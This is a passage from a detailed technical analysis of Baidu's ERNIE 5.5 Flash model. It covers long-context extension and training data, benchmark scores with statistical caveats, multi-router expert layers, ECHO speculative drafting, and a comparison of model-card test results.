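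Dividing every position by 8 brings the largest angle back to 1.3 radians, but it also squeezes neighbouring tokens together, which blurs word order. A widely used refinement called YaRN applies the full division only to the pairs that rotate slowly, leaves the fast ones unchanged and uses a blend for those in between. SGLang's *Ling 2.5 1T*, a deployment guide for a model from Ant Group, lists a fourfold extension with YaRN, from 256K to 1M tokens. SGLang's *Ring 2.6 1T* gives a native length of 128K for a related model and leaves developers to configure YaRN themselves if they need 256K, a twofold extension. ERNIE would need an eightfold extension, larger than either of these.

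It is unclear whether Baidu stretched the model's context window with YaRN or another method, or didn't stretch it at all. The first place to check is the configuration file that comes with the weights, where a scaling entry with a factor of 8 and an original length of 131,072 tokens would suggest stretching.

It is also unclear whether Baidu trained the Preview on longer sequences than Base. In other Baidu research, Ding and colleagues trained a smaller model (10 billion parameters, 1 billion active) on long inputs before testing it on long texts. They did this in "mid-training", a stage between pre-training and post-training. Baidu may have given the Preview a similar stage, since Base had none. But the smaller model's tests stopped at 128K tokens, so they don't suggest that the Preview was trained at a million.

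### The long-text training data

Baidu emphasized long-context understanding and repository-scale code in pre-training because, it says, these abilities are hard to add later. 智东西 describes three kinds of long-text data and says that together they strengthened long-context understanding. The purpose of each is fairly clear from how Baidu built it, though 智东西 doesn't match each one to a skill.

The first kind is natural long documents, which Baidu cleaned and filtered for long-range dependencies. Many long files have few of these. An entry in a product catalogue, for example, is about as predictable from the previous few lines as from the whole file. A novel whose ending depends on a letter in the second chapter is more useful. One common way to find such texts is to have a small model predict the end of a document twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the last few thousand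 tokens before it. If the average loss is 2.10 with the shorter context and 1.95 with the full one (invented numbers), the early part helps predict the ending. Baidu's filter may work differently, but its aim would also be to teach the model to keep using early material throughout a long input.

Baidu also built long sequences by joining natural texts with distractors, which are other texts close to them in meaning. A company's annual report for 2024 might sit among its reports for 2021, 2022 and 2023. To predict a later sentence about 2024 revenue, the model has to use the right report and ignore three that look almost the same. This should train the model to tell similar passages apart and help the indexers rank the right passage above similar ones.

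The rest is synthetic, and it includes three exercises:

- **MRCR-style retrieval.** MRCR is a test in which a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, such as four requests for a poem about the sea. The model has to reproduce, say, the answer to the third. This exercises exact recall and keeping track of order.
- **Question answering with citations.** The model answers and identifies the passage that supports the answer, which ties its claims to the text.
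- **Multi-hop questions.** The model has to find one fact in order to know which second fact to look for, as with the lamp and its bulb.

Some of the code data probably helps with long inputs too. 智东西 lists sequences of commits (saved changes to a program), code reviews, and records that link a requirement to the pull request that fulfilled it. In material like this, understanding a change in one file often requires reading another file or an earlier discussion.

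The synthetic exercises make test scores harder to interpret. A model trained on MRCR-style retrieval will tend to do well on MRCR and similar tests, but part of that gain may not carry over to real work, such as reading a large set of contracts.

### Scores on long-text tests

Citing Baidu's own evaluation, 智东西 reports that Base got good results on six long-context benchmarks and that long-context tasks are among its strengths compared with models of similar size. The article's text doesn't give the tests' names, scores or input lengths, so "good results" could describe performance at 32,000 tokens or at a million. The report does support the narrower claim that keeping only six layers with token-level access did not cause an obvious failure on the tests Baidu chose.

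The Preview scored 79.0 percent on AA-LCR v1.1, according to Baidu's model card, as reproduced by Local Model Watch. AA-LCR comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The original version has 100 questions, each about a set of real documents, such as company reports and legal texts. The sets average about 100,000 tokens. No single passage states the answer, so the model has to combine information from several documents. Version 1.1 may differ in its details.

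| Model | Score without asterisk | Score with asterisk |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7 | 80.7 |
| Hy4 (Tencent) | – | 80.0 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 79.7 | 78.0 |
| ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview | 79.0 | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai) | – | 77.3 |

The scores with asterisks most likely come from Baidu's own runs of rival models, and the other scores from the rivals' developers, although Local Model Watch attributes all the figures to Baidu. The Preview ranks third of the five using the scores with asterisks, but fourth if the developers' higher figures replace them where available.

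These ranks mean little. If version 1.1 still has 100 questions, each is worth one point, and a score of 79 has a standard error of about four points from the choice of questions alone. Comparisons between the models are somewhat more precise because they all answer the same questions, but a gap of one or two points is still too small to separate them. It is fair to put the Preview in the same group as its rivals at around 100,000 tokens.

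That is also higher than leading models scored early in the year, unless the new version of the test is easier. NVIDIA's page on Qwen 3.5 lists AA-LCR scores from 68.7 to 74.0 for six models, without the test's version number. A model's rank on one long-text test can be a poor guide to its rank on another. On the same page, GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro on AA-LCR, by 72.7 to 70.7, but lost on LongBench v2, another test of long documents, by 54.5 to 68.2.

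AA-LCR's inputs of 100,000 tokens fill less than a tenth of the Preview's window and fit within the length Baidu used in pre-training, so the benchmark doesn't test the other nine-tenths. RULER tests whether a model can retrieve planted facts, follow chains of references and count words in artificial texts. The RULER results from Ding and colleagues don't show how the Preview handles longer inputs either, because they stop at 128K and come from a model with a different attention design.

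*100-LongBench* (2025) points out that benchmarks built on realistic tasks often fail to separate a model's long-context ability from its general ability. A strong reasoner that loses a lot of accuracy on long inputs can still score 79, ahead of a weaker model that loses almost none and scores 70. Measuring the loss requires testing the same questions on short inputs, and AA-LCR's single score doesn't include that baseline.

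### Which tasks are most at risk

Modarressi and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on long texts in *NoLiMa* (2025) by hiding one sentence in a text and asking a question that shared almost no words with it. To answer who has been to Dresden, for example, a model might have to find a sentence saying that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House. Of 13 models that accepted at least 128K tokens, 11 scored less than half their short-text accuracy at 32K. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3 percent to 69.7 percent. The task is difficult because attention finds a passage most easily when it resembles the question. This still applies to current models, though they probably do better than the older ones tested.

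In ERNIE, the indexer has to select a passage before an MLA layer can read it. For example, the indexer might keep 2,048 tokens, while 1 percent of the tokens in a text score higher than the one with the answer. In a text of 131,072 tokens, 1,311 would rank higher, so the indexer would select the answer. In a full window, 10,486 would rank higher, and the layer would miss it. The cutoff is about 205,000 tokens, so a lookup in one layer can work at 200,000 tokens and fail at 210,000, with no gradual decline. Six layers with separate indexers give the model several chances to find the answer, which should soften the effect.

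The HCA layers have a different problem. Each reads 8,192 compressed entries at a full window, compared with 1,024 at 128K. If one relevant entry gets half of a head's attention at 128K and all the others score equally low, its share falls to 11 percent at a million tokens. To restore that share, the head would have to score the relevant entry higher relative to the others, which training on shorter texts does not require.

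Sparse attention that selects tokens with an indexer does not necessarily hurt performance at around 100,000 tokens. DeepSeek reports that V3.2, which uses this method, scored four points higher on AA-LCR in independent testing than its predecessor, which has no indexer. But every attention layer in V3.2 can access individual tokens anywhere in the text, while only six of ERNIE's layers can.

The ranking below is a judgement based on these findings and on ERNIE's design, for inputs well beyond 128K.

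| Task | Likely risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising the main themes | Lower | Themes recur, and all 37 HCA layers cover the whole text |
| Finding a detail that shares words with the question | Moderate | The shared words help the indexer |
| Finding a detail the question describes in other words | High | The indexer has little to match |
| Telling apart near-identical versions of a passage | High | Lookalikes compete for the same places |
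| Following several linked facts | High | One missed step spoils the answer |
| Counting or listing every instance | Highest | One omission is enough to make the answer wrong |

A fluent summary of a 900,000-token archive may leave out an important exception without the reader noticing.

### A test on one's own documents

All the long-text scores above come from Baidu, and none is known to cover inputs of a million tokens. Developers who plan to use very long inputs should therefore test how long an input the model can handle reliably on their own material. The following test needs 15 long texts and 40 questions.

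1. Choose a large body of typical documents as background. Write 30 short passages in the same style, of no more than 100 tokens each, with facts that appear nowhere else.
2. Write a question for each passage. For ten of them, plant a lookalike elsewhere with a different date or amount. For another ten, word the question differently from the passage. Make the last ten depend on a second passage far away in the text. Then add ten questions that the documents don't answer, to see whether the model invents something.
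3. Build texts of 8,000, 32,000, 128,000, 512,000 and 1,000,000 tokens, counted with the model's own tokenizer. The longest leaves about 48,000 tokens of the window for the question, any reasoning and the answer.
4. Make three versions of each text and rotate the passages, so that every answer appears once in the first third, once in the middle and once in the last third. Liu and colleagues found in *Lost in the Middle* (2023) that models often did worst with information in the middle.
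5. Put the question after the documents and ask one question per request. Keep the number format, engine version and sampling settings the same throughout.
6. Ask every question once with no documents at all. Discard any that the model still gets right, since it may be guessing or recalling its training data.

Putting the question last also saves computation. If the engine can reuse the cache for a shared opening, it processes each text only once for all 40 questions, or about 5 million tokens in total. Without reuse, it processes about 200 million. A developer can start with the three shorter lengths and continue only if the model passes.

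Each length yields 90 answers to the 30 answerable questions. Suppose 81 are correct at 8,000 tokens, 79 at 128,000 and 63 at 512,000. The model would then keep 98 percent of its short-text accuracy at 128,000 tokens and 78 percent at 512,000, so with a threshold of 95 percent, its reliable length lies between those two lengths. Testing one more text at 256,000 tokens would narrow the range. With 90 answers per length, a drop of two or three correct answers could easily be chance. Each of the three positions has only 30 answers, so differences between them mean little unless they reach about 15 percentage points.

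Results for each type of question are worth checking separately. If the model fails only the linked questions at 512,000 tokens, asking for the first fact in one request and the second in another may be enough. If it also misses simple details, it is safer to split the documents into parts of about 100,000 tokens, question each part and combine the answers.

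## How expert layers and built-in drafting save computation

Attention determines how computation grows with the length of a text, but the experts hold nearly all of ERNIE 5.5 Flash's parameters. The model runs them on shortened vectors, which cuts their arithmetic by more than 40 percent, and combines the scores of several routers to choose which experts to use. It also reuses its last layer to draft upcoming tokens, so one pass through the full model can yield several tokens. Drafting makes generation faster but adds arithmetic, because some drafts are wrong. Baidu's researchers tested the routers and the drafting method on models with 10 billion parameters, where most gains in average test scores were between half a point and one point.

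### Experts that work on shorter vectors

The vector for "the" in the sentence about Ana's lamp has 4,096 numbers when it reaches one of the 42 expert layers. The layer multiplies it by a matrix that reduces it to 2,048 numbers, and the experts work on this shorter vector, called a latent. The layer adds up the outputs of the ten experts selected from 512, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and a second matrix expands the result back to 4,096 numbers. The layer then adds the shared expert's output.

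The saving follows from the size of an expert. Each one is a gated network, which normally has three matrices. Baidu gives the experts an inner width of 2,048, so each has

3 × 2,048 × 2,048 = 12.6 million parameters

Across 42 layers with 512 experts each, the experts have 271 billion parameters, which is consistent with the model's total of 280 billion. Experts with the same inner width would need 541 billion if they worked on the full 4,096 numbers.

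For each token, the ten selected experts use 126 million parameters per layer, compared with 252 million for full-width experts. The two matrices that shorten and expand the vector add 17 million, so the layer does about 57 percent of the full-width arithmetic. 智东西 reports that the design roughly halves both the experts' computation and the communication between chips. Large deployments spread the experts over several GPUs and send each token's vector to every GPU that holds one of its ten experts. Shorter vectors reduce this from 40,960 numbers per token per layer to 20,480, and also halve the data sent back.

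An expert can only use the information that remains after the vector has been shortened. *Multi-View Latent MoE* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2026), the main paper on these layers, does not make clear whether, or by how much, this lowers quality, because all three designs it compares already have latent experts.

ERNIE uses a variant called Stable LatentMoE, which Zhao and colleagues credit to Moonshot, the Chinese company that developed Kimi K3. According to 智东西, the variant rescales the combined output before expanding it and uses a different activation function inside the experts. Both changes make training more stable by keeping the outputs at a suitable size through 43 layers.

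### How a single router entrenches its mistakes

In most mixture-of-experts models, each layer has one router, a matrix that turns a token's vector into one score per expert. Suppose expert 7 would handle "the" in this sentence better than any other expert, but it ranks eleventh and the layer runs only the top ten. Training then can't measure how much expert 7 would have improved the prediction. The ten experts that ran get better at similar tokens while expert 7 learns nothing from this one, so it is at a greater disadvantage the next time a similar token appears.

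Load balancing doesn't solve this. ERNIE adds a bias to each expert's score during selection, raising the bias for underused experts and lowering it for overused ones. Expert 7 may receive more tokens overall as a result, but its bias is the same for every token, so it can't help match the expert with the tokens that suit it.

Zhao and colleagues checked how well a single router ranks the experts. They ran all 256 experts in each layer of a 24-layer model on a sample of tokens. They then ranked the experts by output size, relative to each expert's own average, and compared this with the router's ranking. The rank correlation was 0.1245, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was weakest in the middle and deeper layers.

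The size of an expert's output is only an indirect measure of its usefulness, because a large output can also make the prediction worse. On its release page, Baidu describes the result as a weak link between router scores and the experts' real usefulness, which is more than this measurement shows. A more direct test would replace one selected expert with another and measure the change in prediction error.

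### Adding up the scores of several routers

The method Baidu uses, Multi-Router, gives each layer several routers with different random starting values. Each router r has its own weights wᵢ⁽ʳ⁾ for expert i. The layer computes a score between 0 and 1 from each router with the sigmoid function σ, adds the scores up and selects the k experts with the highest totals:

sᵢ = Σᵣ σ(wᵢ⁽ʳ⁾ · h)

selected experts = the k with the highest sᵢ + bᵢ

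Here h is the token's vector and bᵢ is the balancing bias. The weight of each selected expert's output is its share of the selected experts' total score, without the bias, multiplied by a number that the model learns for that expert:

gᵢ = αᵢ · sᵢ / Σⱼ sⱼ

In this invented example, a layer with two routers has to choose two of three experts, and all biases are zero:

| Expert | Router 1 | Router 2 | Total |
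|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Router 1 alone would select A and C. With the totals, the model selects A, which has a very high score from one router, and B, which has fairly good scores from both. B now runs on this token and is trained on it, and training can correct its score in both routers. An expert that both routers score too low still won't be selected, so the method makes entrenched mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

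The layer applies the sigmoid to each router's raw result, then adds the outputs. If it added the raw results first, two routers would be equivalent to one router whose weights are the sum of theirs. For example, raw results of 3 and −1 would count the same as 1 and 1. Applying the sigmoid first gives totals of 1.22 and 1.46.

Zhao and colleagues tested several ways of combining the scores. The table shows how much each lowered the training loss, which was 2.3825 with a single router.

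| Method | Change in loss |
|---|---|
| Two routers, sum of scores | −0.0045 |
| Three routers, sum of scores | −0.0051 |
| Two routers, each normalised before summing | −0.0037 |
| Two routers, higher score only | −0.0037 |
| Two routers, geometric mean | −0.0037 |
| Two routers, product | −0.0034 |
| Two routers, sum minus a penalty for disagreement | −0.0033 |

Two nearly identical training runs differed by up to 0.0012. Every method in the table beat a single router by more than that, but the differences between the two-router methods are too small to show that summing is best. The third router's gain of 0.0006 is also smaller than the difference between those runs. Baidu says ERNIE uses "several" routers but doesn't give the number.

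Each additional router adds about 88 million parameters to ERNIE across all 42 layers, or 0.03 percent of the total, and the number of experts that run stays the same. An extra router therefore probably has little effect on speed. The paper doesn't provide a direct comparison, since it gives a training speed of 17,375 tokens per second per chip with two routers but no figure for one.

### How much the extra routers help

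With two routers, the correlation between scores and output size rose from 0.1245 to 0.1346, with improvements in 17 of 24 layers. The largest absolute gain was in layer 7, from 0.0982 to 0.1388, and the largest relative gain was 58 percent in layer 20, from 0.0625 to 0.0986. Baidu describes the scores as correlating "noticeably better" with usefulness, but most of the mismatch remains.

After 708 billion training tokens, the model with two routers averaged 33.69 percent over nine tests, compared with 33.07 for the baseline. About half of that gain came from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where the score rose from 30.00 to 32.86. Random guessing gets 25 percent on GPQA. Its largest version has only 546 questions, so each score has a standard error of at least two points. Without GPQA, the average gain is 0.34 points. Zhao and colleagues trained each design once, with the same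 random seed. The lower loss is therefore better evidence for Multi-Router than the test scores are.

Veselý and Jitaru (2026), in *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?*, studied the same idea independently at the University of Groningen. They trained small networks with up to 32 routers on two image tasks and two tasks predicting numbers from tables. More routers lowered the error on three of the four tasks, by up to about 10 percent, with little further gain beyond 16. On the fourth, using one router helped considerably, but adding more did not. They concluded that the extra training required for more routers offset the mild benefit.

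That conclusion about overhead doesn't apply to ERNIE, because the routers in the Groningen study were multi-layer networks and Baidu's are single matrices. Every expert in the study also contributed to every input, so none lacked training as expert 7 did. The study does support two of Baidu's choices. Veselý and Jitaru found that rewarding routers for differing from each other had no consistent effect, and Zhao and colleagues also relied only on different starting values. Veselý and Jitaru also found that averaging the routers' weights, which is close to summing their scores, worked better than a geometric mean on three of the four tasks.

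### Multi-View, the fuller method in the same paper

The main proposal in Zhao and colleagues' paper is Multi-View, which also uses the router scores to change what each expert receives. In Multi-Router, all selected experts get the same shortened vector. Multi-View has one shortening matrix per router and therefore produces several versions, or views, of the vector. Each expert gets a mixture of them in proportion to its scores:

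share of view m for expert i = sₘ,ᵢ / Σₙ sₙ,ᵢ

In the example above, expert A has scores of 0.9 and 0.2, so 82 percent of its input comes from the first view and 18 percent from the second. Expert B's input comes equally from both. The layer mixes the views before running the experts, so each expert still runs only once.

The trained model uses these differences. When Zhao and colleagues shuffled the proportions among the experts selected for each token in the last layer, the loss rose by 0.0134. The two routers had also become very different, and their top eight experts overlapped by the equivalent of only about two. Multi-View averaged 34.25 percent on the nine tests, 1.18 points above the baseline, although it too gained most on GPQA (5.60 points).

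ERNIE 5.5 Flash appears to use only Multi-Router. Baidu names that method in its description and mentions a single step from 4,096 to 2,048 numbers, with no mixing of views. The 1.18-point gain therefore doesn't apply to the released model. The closest published result is the 0.62-point gain with two routers.

### Drafting several tokens and checking them together

In ordinary decoding, each pass through all 43 layers produces one token. Speculative decoding can produce several per pass. A lightweight component proposes the next few tokens, and the full model verifies them before the engine adds any to the output (vLLM, 2026, *Exploring Speculative Decoding in vLLM on AMD GPUs*).

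Suppose the full model has just continued the sentence about Ana with "bulb", and the drafter proposes a full stop, "Then" and "she" as the next three tokens. The engine runs "bulb" and the drafted tokens through the full model in a single pass, much as it would process a short prompt, and gets the full model's prediction after each one. If the full model also predicts the full stop and "Then", but predicts "it" instead of "she", the engine keeps the first two drafted tokens and replaces the third with "it". The pass has then produced three tokens, and it would still have produced one if the first drafted token had been wrong.

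This comparison is enough when the model always writes its most likely token. When it samples from several possibilities, the engine needs a rule that preserves their probabilities. It accepts a drafted token x with probability

min(1, p(x) / q(x))

where p is the full model's probability for x and q is the drafter's. Suppose the drafter gives "she" 90 percent and "it" 10 percent, and the full model gives them 70 and 30. The engine keeps a drafted "she" 78 percent of the time and otherwise writes "it", and it always keeps a drafted "it". "She" then appears in 0.9 × 0.78 = 70 percent of cases, as it would without drafting. The engine accepts the draft 80 percent of the time overall. A poor drafter makes this method slower, but in principle it doesn't make the text worse.

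The engine has to discard everything after the first rejected draft, so early drafts matter most. If aᵢ is the chance that the engine accepts draft i after accepting all the drafts before it, the average number of tokens from one check of K drafts is

E[τ] = 1 + Σ (a₁ × a₂ × … × a_d), summed over d = 1 to K

The 1 stands for the token that the full model supplies itself. With three drafts and an acceptance rate of 0.8 for each,

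E[τ] = 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ = 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 2.95 tokens per check

Longer drafts bring diminishing returns, particularly at low acceptance rates:

| Acceptance rate | 1 draft | 3 drafts | 7 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.60 | 2.18 | 2.46 |
| 0.8 | 1.80 | 2.95 | 4.16 |
| 0.9 | 1.90 | 3.44 | 5.70 |

The order of the rates matters too. Rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give 3.12 tokens per check, and the same rates in reverse give 2.76.

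### ECHO uses the last layer as the drafter

Many recent models learn to draft during pre-training through multi-token prediction (MTP). DeepSeek-V3, for example, has an extra module after its last layer that predicts one token further ahead. Predicting two tokens further would take a second module. Zhou, Shang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ECHO* that this arrangement wastes much of the training signal, because errors in the later predictions mostly adjust the extra modules rather than the model itself.

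ECHO, which stands for Efficient Causal Self-Recursion, replaces the modules with the model's own last layer. In the equation below, T is that layer, h₁ is its normal output, e(xₜ) is the vector for the token just predicted, and F is a small layer that merges the two:

hₜ = T(F(hₜ₋₁, e(xₜ))) for t > 1

For Ana's sentence, the full model produces h₁ and predicts "bulb" from it. F merges h₁ with the vector for "bulb", the last layer processes the result into h₂, and the model predicts the full stop from that. F merges h₂ with the vector for the full stop, and the model predicts "Then" in the same way. Apart from F, every parameter in these steps is also used in ordinary next-token prediction, so training on the later tokens changes the model directly. 智东西 says the drafter adds no parameters, which is true except for F.

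Each step also needs the output head, the matrix that turns a vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary. Baidu's version, MultiMax, learns to adjust scores differently depending on their range, which suppresses the many implausible tokens while keeping a variety of plausible ones. The tokenizer has about 200,000 entries. To help with arithmetic, it splits numbers from right to left into groups of up to three digits, so 1234567 becomes 1, 234 and 567.

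With a vocabulary of that size, the output head has about 0.8 billion parameters. One layer uses roughly another 0.3 billion per token, so a draft step uses 1.1 billion parameters, about 8 percent of the number used in a full pass.

For a single user, the speedup depends mostly on how much data the chip has to read, so these figures allow a rough estimate. In FP8, a normal pass reads 14 GB of parameters, including 5.3 GB for the ten selected experts in each layer. Checking three drafted tokens means processing four tokens, each with its own ten experts per layer. If the four selections were unrelated, the check would use about 39 different experts per layer and read 29 GB. Drafting adds another 3 GB. At 2.95 tokens per check, that comes to 11 GB per token, a speedup of 1.3. If all four tokens used the same experts, the speedup would be 2.4. Neighbouring tokens probably share some experts,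 so the real speedup should be between these two values.

On a busy server, other users' tokens already require most of the experts, so checking drafts means reading few additional ones. But it adds arithmetic, because the model processes four tokens for every 2.95 it produces, 36 percent more than without drafting. When the chips are already short of computing capacity, drafting may not help. In vLLM's experiments on AMD chips, drafting's effect on throughput varied with the drafting method, the number of drafts, the model and the workload.

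### Gains over ordinary multi-token prediction

Zhou and colleagues compared ECHO with DeepSeek's MTP in models with 10 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active. They trained each model on 600 billion tokens with the same recipe, which took about three days on 192 H800 chips. The depth in the table is the number of tokens beyond the next one that the model learned to predict. The added computation is the average number of times each training step ran the extra layer or module. The score is the mean over 14 tests of mathematics, reasoning, knowledge and code.

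| Version | Depths trained | Added cost | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTP, depth 1 | 1 | 1 | 35.22 |
| ECHO, depth 1 | 1 | 1 | 35.73 |
| MTP, depth 3 | 1 to 3 | 3 | 35.38 |
| ECHO, depth 3 | 1 to 3 | 3 | 36.36 |
| ECHO, sampled depth up to 3 | 1 to 3 | 1.5 | 36.34 |
| ECHO, sampled depth up to 7 | 1 to 7 | 2 | 35.57 |

ECHO led by about half a point at depth 1 and by one point at depth 3. The sampled versions draw a depth at random for each training step. The first uses depth 1 with a probability of 0.6, depth 2 with 0.3 and depth 3 with 0.1, for an average depth of 1.5. It always trains the first draft, which affects accepted length most. It scored 36.34, practically the same as the 36.36 of the version that trained all three depths at every step, with half the added computation. This saving applies only to the extra predictions, which account for a small part of the total training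 computation.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that ECHO benefits from greater depth while ordinary MTP soon stops improving. That conclusion depends heavily on one test, a set of reasoning tasks called BBH. From depth 1 to depth 3, MTP's BBH score fell from 46.91 to 40.18, while ECHO's rose from 46.44 to 50.02. Without BBH, ECHO's lead at depth 3 shrinks from 0.97 to 0.29 points, and MTP gains more from the greater depth than ECHO does (0.70 points versus 0.39), which reverses the conclusion. Excluding a test after seeing the results isn't a fair way to judge a method, but a claim that depends this much on one score needs a repeat run. Zhou and colleagues repeated only the depth-1 comparison.

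The result at depth 1 is more solid:

| Comparison at depth 1 | ECHO | MTP | ECHO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 35.73 | 35.22 | 0.52 |
| Repeat run | 36.08 | 35.30 | 0.78 |
| First run, twice the training tokens | 37.42 | 36.93 | 0.50 |

ECHO's own average rose by 0.35 points between the first run and the repeat, so a lead of half a point is not much larger than the variation between runs. But ECHO led in both runs, most clearly in code, by 1.35 and 1.69 points. In mathematics, it went from 0.79 points ahead to 0.73 behind. The code result also depends on few problems. On HumanEval+, a test with 164 programming tasks, ECHO solved five more than MTP in each of the three comparisons, which alone accounts for about 0.2 points of its overall lead. Five of the 14 scores in the first run come from an internal evaluation platform whose exact scoring rules Baidu hasn't published.

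ECHO's next-token loss was 0.004 to 0.005 higher than MTP's throughout training, an increase about as large as the reduction from a second router. Zhou and colleagues interpret ECHO as regularisation that pushes the model toward features that help predict several tokens ahead, which may improve its answers without making the next token easier to predict. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it separately.

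The lead grew after fine-tuning on conversations. The version with sampled depth up to 3 averaged 37.88, compared with 36.27 for depth-1 MTP, and the version with depth up to 7 averaged 38.37. Each score comes from a single run, and one mathematics test accounts for a third of the shallower version's lead over depth-1 MTP. Before fine-tuning, the deeper version had done worse than the shallower one, and Zhou and colleagues leave the reason to future work.

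### Accepted length on open-ended text

Drafting is easiest when the next tokens are nearly certain, as in the standard parts of a short program. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested drafters on five predictable tasks, such as school mathematics and short coding problems, and five open-ended ones, including chat, summarisation and real software repairs from SWE-bench. Every drafter proposed seven tokens per check. The competing drafters were EAGLE-3, which drafts one token at a time, and DFlash and DSpark, which draft a whole block at once. All three are separate drafters that developers train after finishing the main model.

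ECHO had the longest accepted length on open-ended text, and its advantage grew as the text became less predictable. Its lead over the better of two EAGLE-3 versions was largest on SWE-bench. This matters for a model aimed at coding agents because their work resembles SWE-bench more than short exercises. Block drafters did relatively well on simple code and mathematics, where long stretches of the output follow from what came before.

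Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for ECHO's advantage. First, it drafts token by token, so each drafted token can build on the one before, whereas a block drafter predicts seven positions at once. Second, ECHO was trained alongside the main model on the full pre-training data, while the other drafters were trained afterwards on a much smaller set. Initializing EAGLE-3 with weights from an MTP module trained during pre-training increased its accepted length, which supports the second explanation. ECHO also avoids separate training, which took about 22 hours on 24 H800 chips for EAGLE-3 and 55 hours for DSpark.

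For this comparison, Zhou and colleagues ran DSpark without the scheduler that normally shortens unpromising drafts, because the scheduler needs calibration for each chip and type of workload. They also left out question answering and answers based on retrieved documents, because the outputs were too short to measure reliably. Drafting would save little time anyway for someone who gives the model a long contract and asks for one date, since nearly all of that time goes into prefill.

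Sampling settings also affect how often the engine accepts drafts. In these tests, the drafter sampled at the same temperature (degree of randomness) as the main model. When ten continuations are equally likely, the engine accepts every draft if the drafter samples from the same ten with the same probabilities, but only a tenth of drafts if it always proposes the same one.

### Which ECHO results apply to ERNIE 5.5 Flash

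智东西 reports that Baidu pre-trained ERNIE 5.5 Flash with single-step ECHO, so the model learned to predict only one token beyond the next. The matching experiment is ECHO at depth 1, which led by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The scores for depth 3 and sampled depth, and the larger leads after fine-tuning, come from training that ERNIE didn't have. Baidu says single-step ECHO clearly improved ERNIE's reasoning and code, but 智东西 gives no figures.

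ERNIE's drafting layer was trained to draft one step ahead, but it can run again on its own output to draft further. 智东西 reports that it drafts several tokens in a row, with a higher acceptance rate than an attached MTP module trained the same way. In the small models, versions of ECHO trained to depth 3 kept gaining accepted length at a nearly constant rate up to seven drafts, while MTP trained to the same depth levelled off. That test used only mathematics and short coding problems, and the models always chose the most likely token. ERNIE was trained only to depth 1, so its acceptance rate may fall sooner.

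How well drafting works on long inputs is unknown. The small models were pre-trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, and none of the drafting tests were designed for inputs close to a million tokens. A drafted token in a very long text may also depend on a detail that only the MLA layers can retrieve. The drafter runs one layer, so it has to rely on what the last full pass retrieved.

Post-training may have affected how well the Preview drafts. It changed the last layer, and because the drafter is that same layer, the two still match to some extent. Drafting, however, also depends on the merging layer F and on how well the last layer handles its own output. Zhou and colleagues kept training the extra predictions during fine-tuning. If Baidu did the same, the Preview should draft about as well as Base. Otherwise, acceptance may have dropped, and the best number of drafts could be lower than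 for Base. Developers can check by running a sample of their own prompts with one, three and five drafts and comparing acceptance rates and decode speeds.

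## Test scores and hands-on reviews

In Baidu's own comparison, the Preview scores about the same as Tencent's Hy4 and slightly higher than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on average across 12 tests of coding, office work, tool use and reasoning. It does best on office tasks and command-line work, but falls behind on software engineering and on assignments from banking, consulting and law. Outside evidence is so far limited to one score from a public voting site and two reviews that Chinese technology outlets published the day after the release.

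### The model-card comparison

The Preview's model card has a table of 20 tests. Local Model Watch reproduces 13 of them, with a selection of rivals that favours open-weight models. The table below leaves out AA-LCR, the long-document test on which the Preview came third or fourth of five. Higher scores are better on every test.

| Test | What it asks of a model | Preview | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Hy4 | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3-Flash |
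|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks in a command line | 46.5 | 42.3 / 40.9\* | 44.4 / 42.4\* | 41.8 / 38.8\* | 35.8 / 37.9\* |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Solve software engineering tasks | 71.2 | 77.0 | 74.9 | 66.9 | 63.4 |
| NL2Repo-Bench | Write a whole codebase from a description | 64.8 | 68.1 / 62.7\* | 65.8\* | 58.0 / 58.8\* | 56.3 / 57.5\* |
| CookieBench | Solve coding tasks as an agent | 88.2 | 87.9\* | 88.8\* | 80.4\* | 76.9\* |
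| AutomationBench | Automate business workflows | 61.9 | 60.5 / 57.2\* | 56.2 / 55.2\* | 48.2 / 50.7\* | 48.8 / 48.7\* |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | Do assignments from banking, consulting and law | 64.2 | 69.8 / 43.9\* | 77.6 / 75.0\* | 56.6 / 59.2\* | 52.8 / 52.9\* |
| SpreadsheetBench V2 | Edit and analyse spreadsheets | 36.4 | 34.7\* | 34.5\* | 32.7\* | 31.5\* |
| OfficeQA Pro V2 | Answer questions from a large document archive | 67.9 | 63.4\* | 63.8\* | 59.3\* | 64.4\* |
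| SkillsBench 1.1 | Follow packaged instructions for specialised tasks | 73.5 | 67.5\* | 77.4\* | 62.0\* | 65.4\* |
| Toolathlon-Verified | Use many different applications in one task | 75.0 | 71.2\* | 73.1\* | 73.0 / 72.2\* | 78.5 / 76.8\* |
| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | 87.4 | 80.3\* | 91.8\* | 77.8\* | 74.6\* |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), no tools | Answer expert-level exam questions | 46.4† | 44.0† | 46.7\*† | 42.0† | 39.9 |

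In coding, the Preview leads on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 2.1 points ahead of the higher of Hy4's scores. An earlier version of that test had 89 tasks, so if this one is about the same size, the lead is about two tasks. On DeepSWE, the Preview is 5.8 points behind DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 3.7 behind Hy4, but ahead of both GLM models. The top three models on CookieBench are within a point of each other.

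The model is strongest at office work, ranking first on three of the four tests. Its training may explain this. According to *低调追赶的文心，一口气打出了快、省、开源三张牌*, an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), Baidu post-trained the model on 300,000 simulated workspaces with 10 million files from fields such as finance and law. Baidu also used more than 14 million coding tasks with runnable code.

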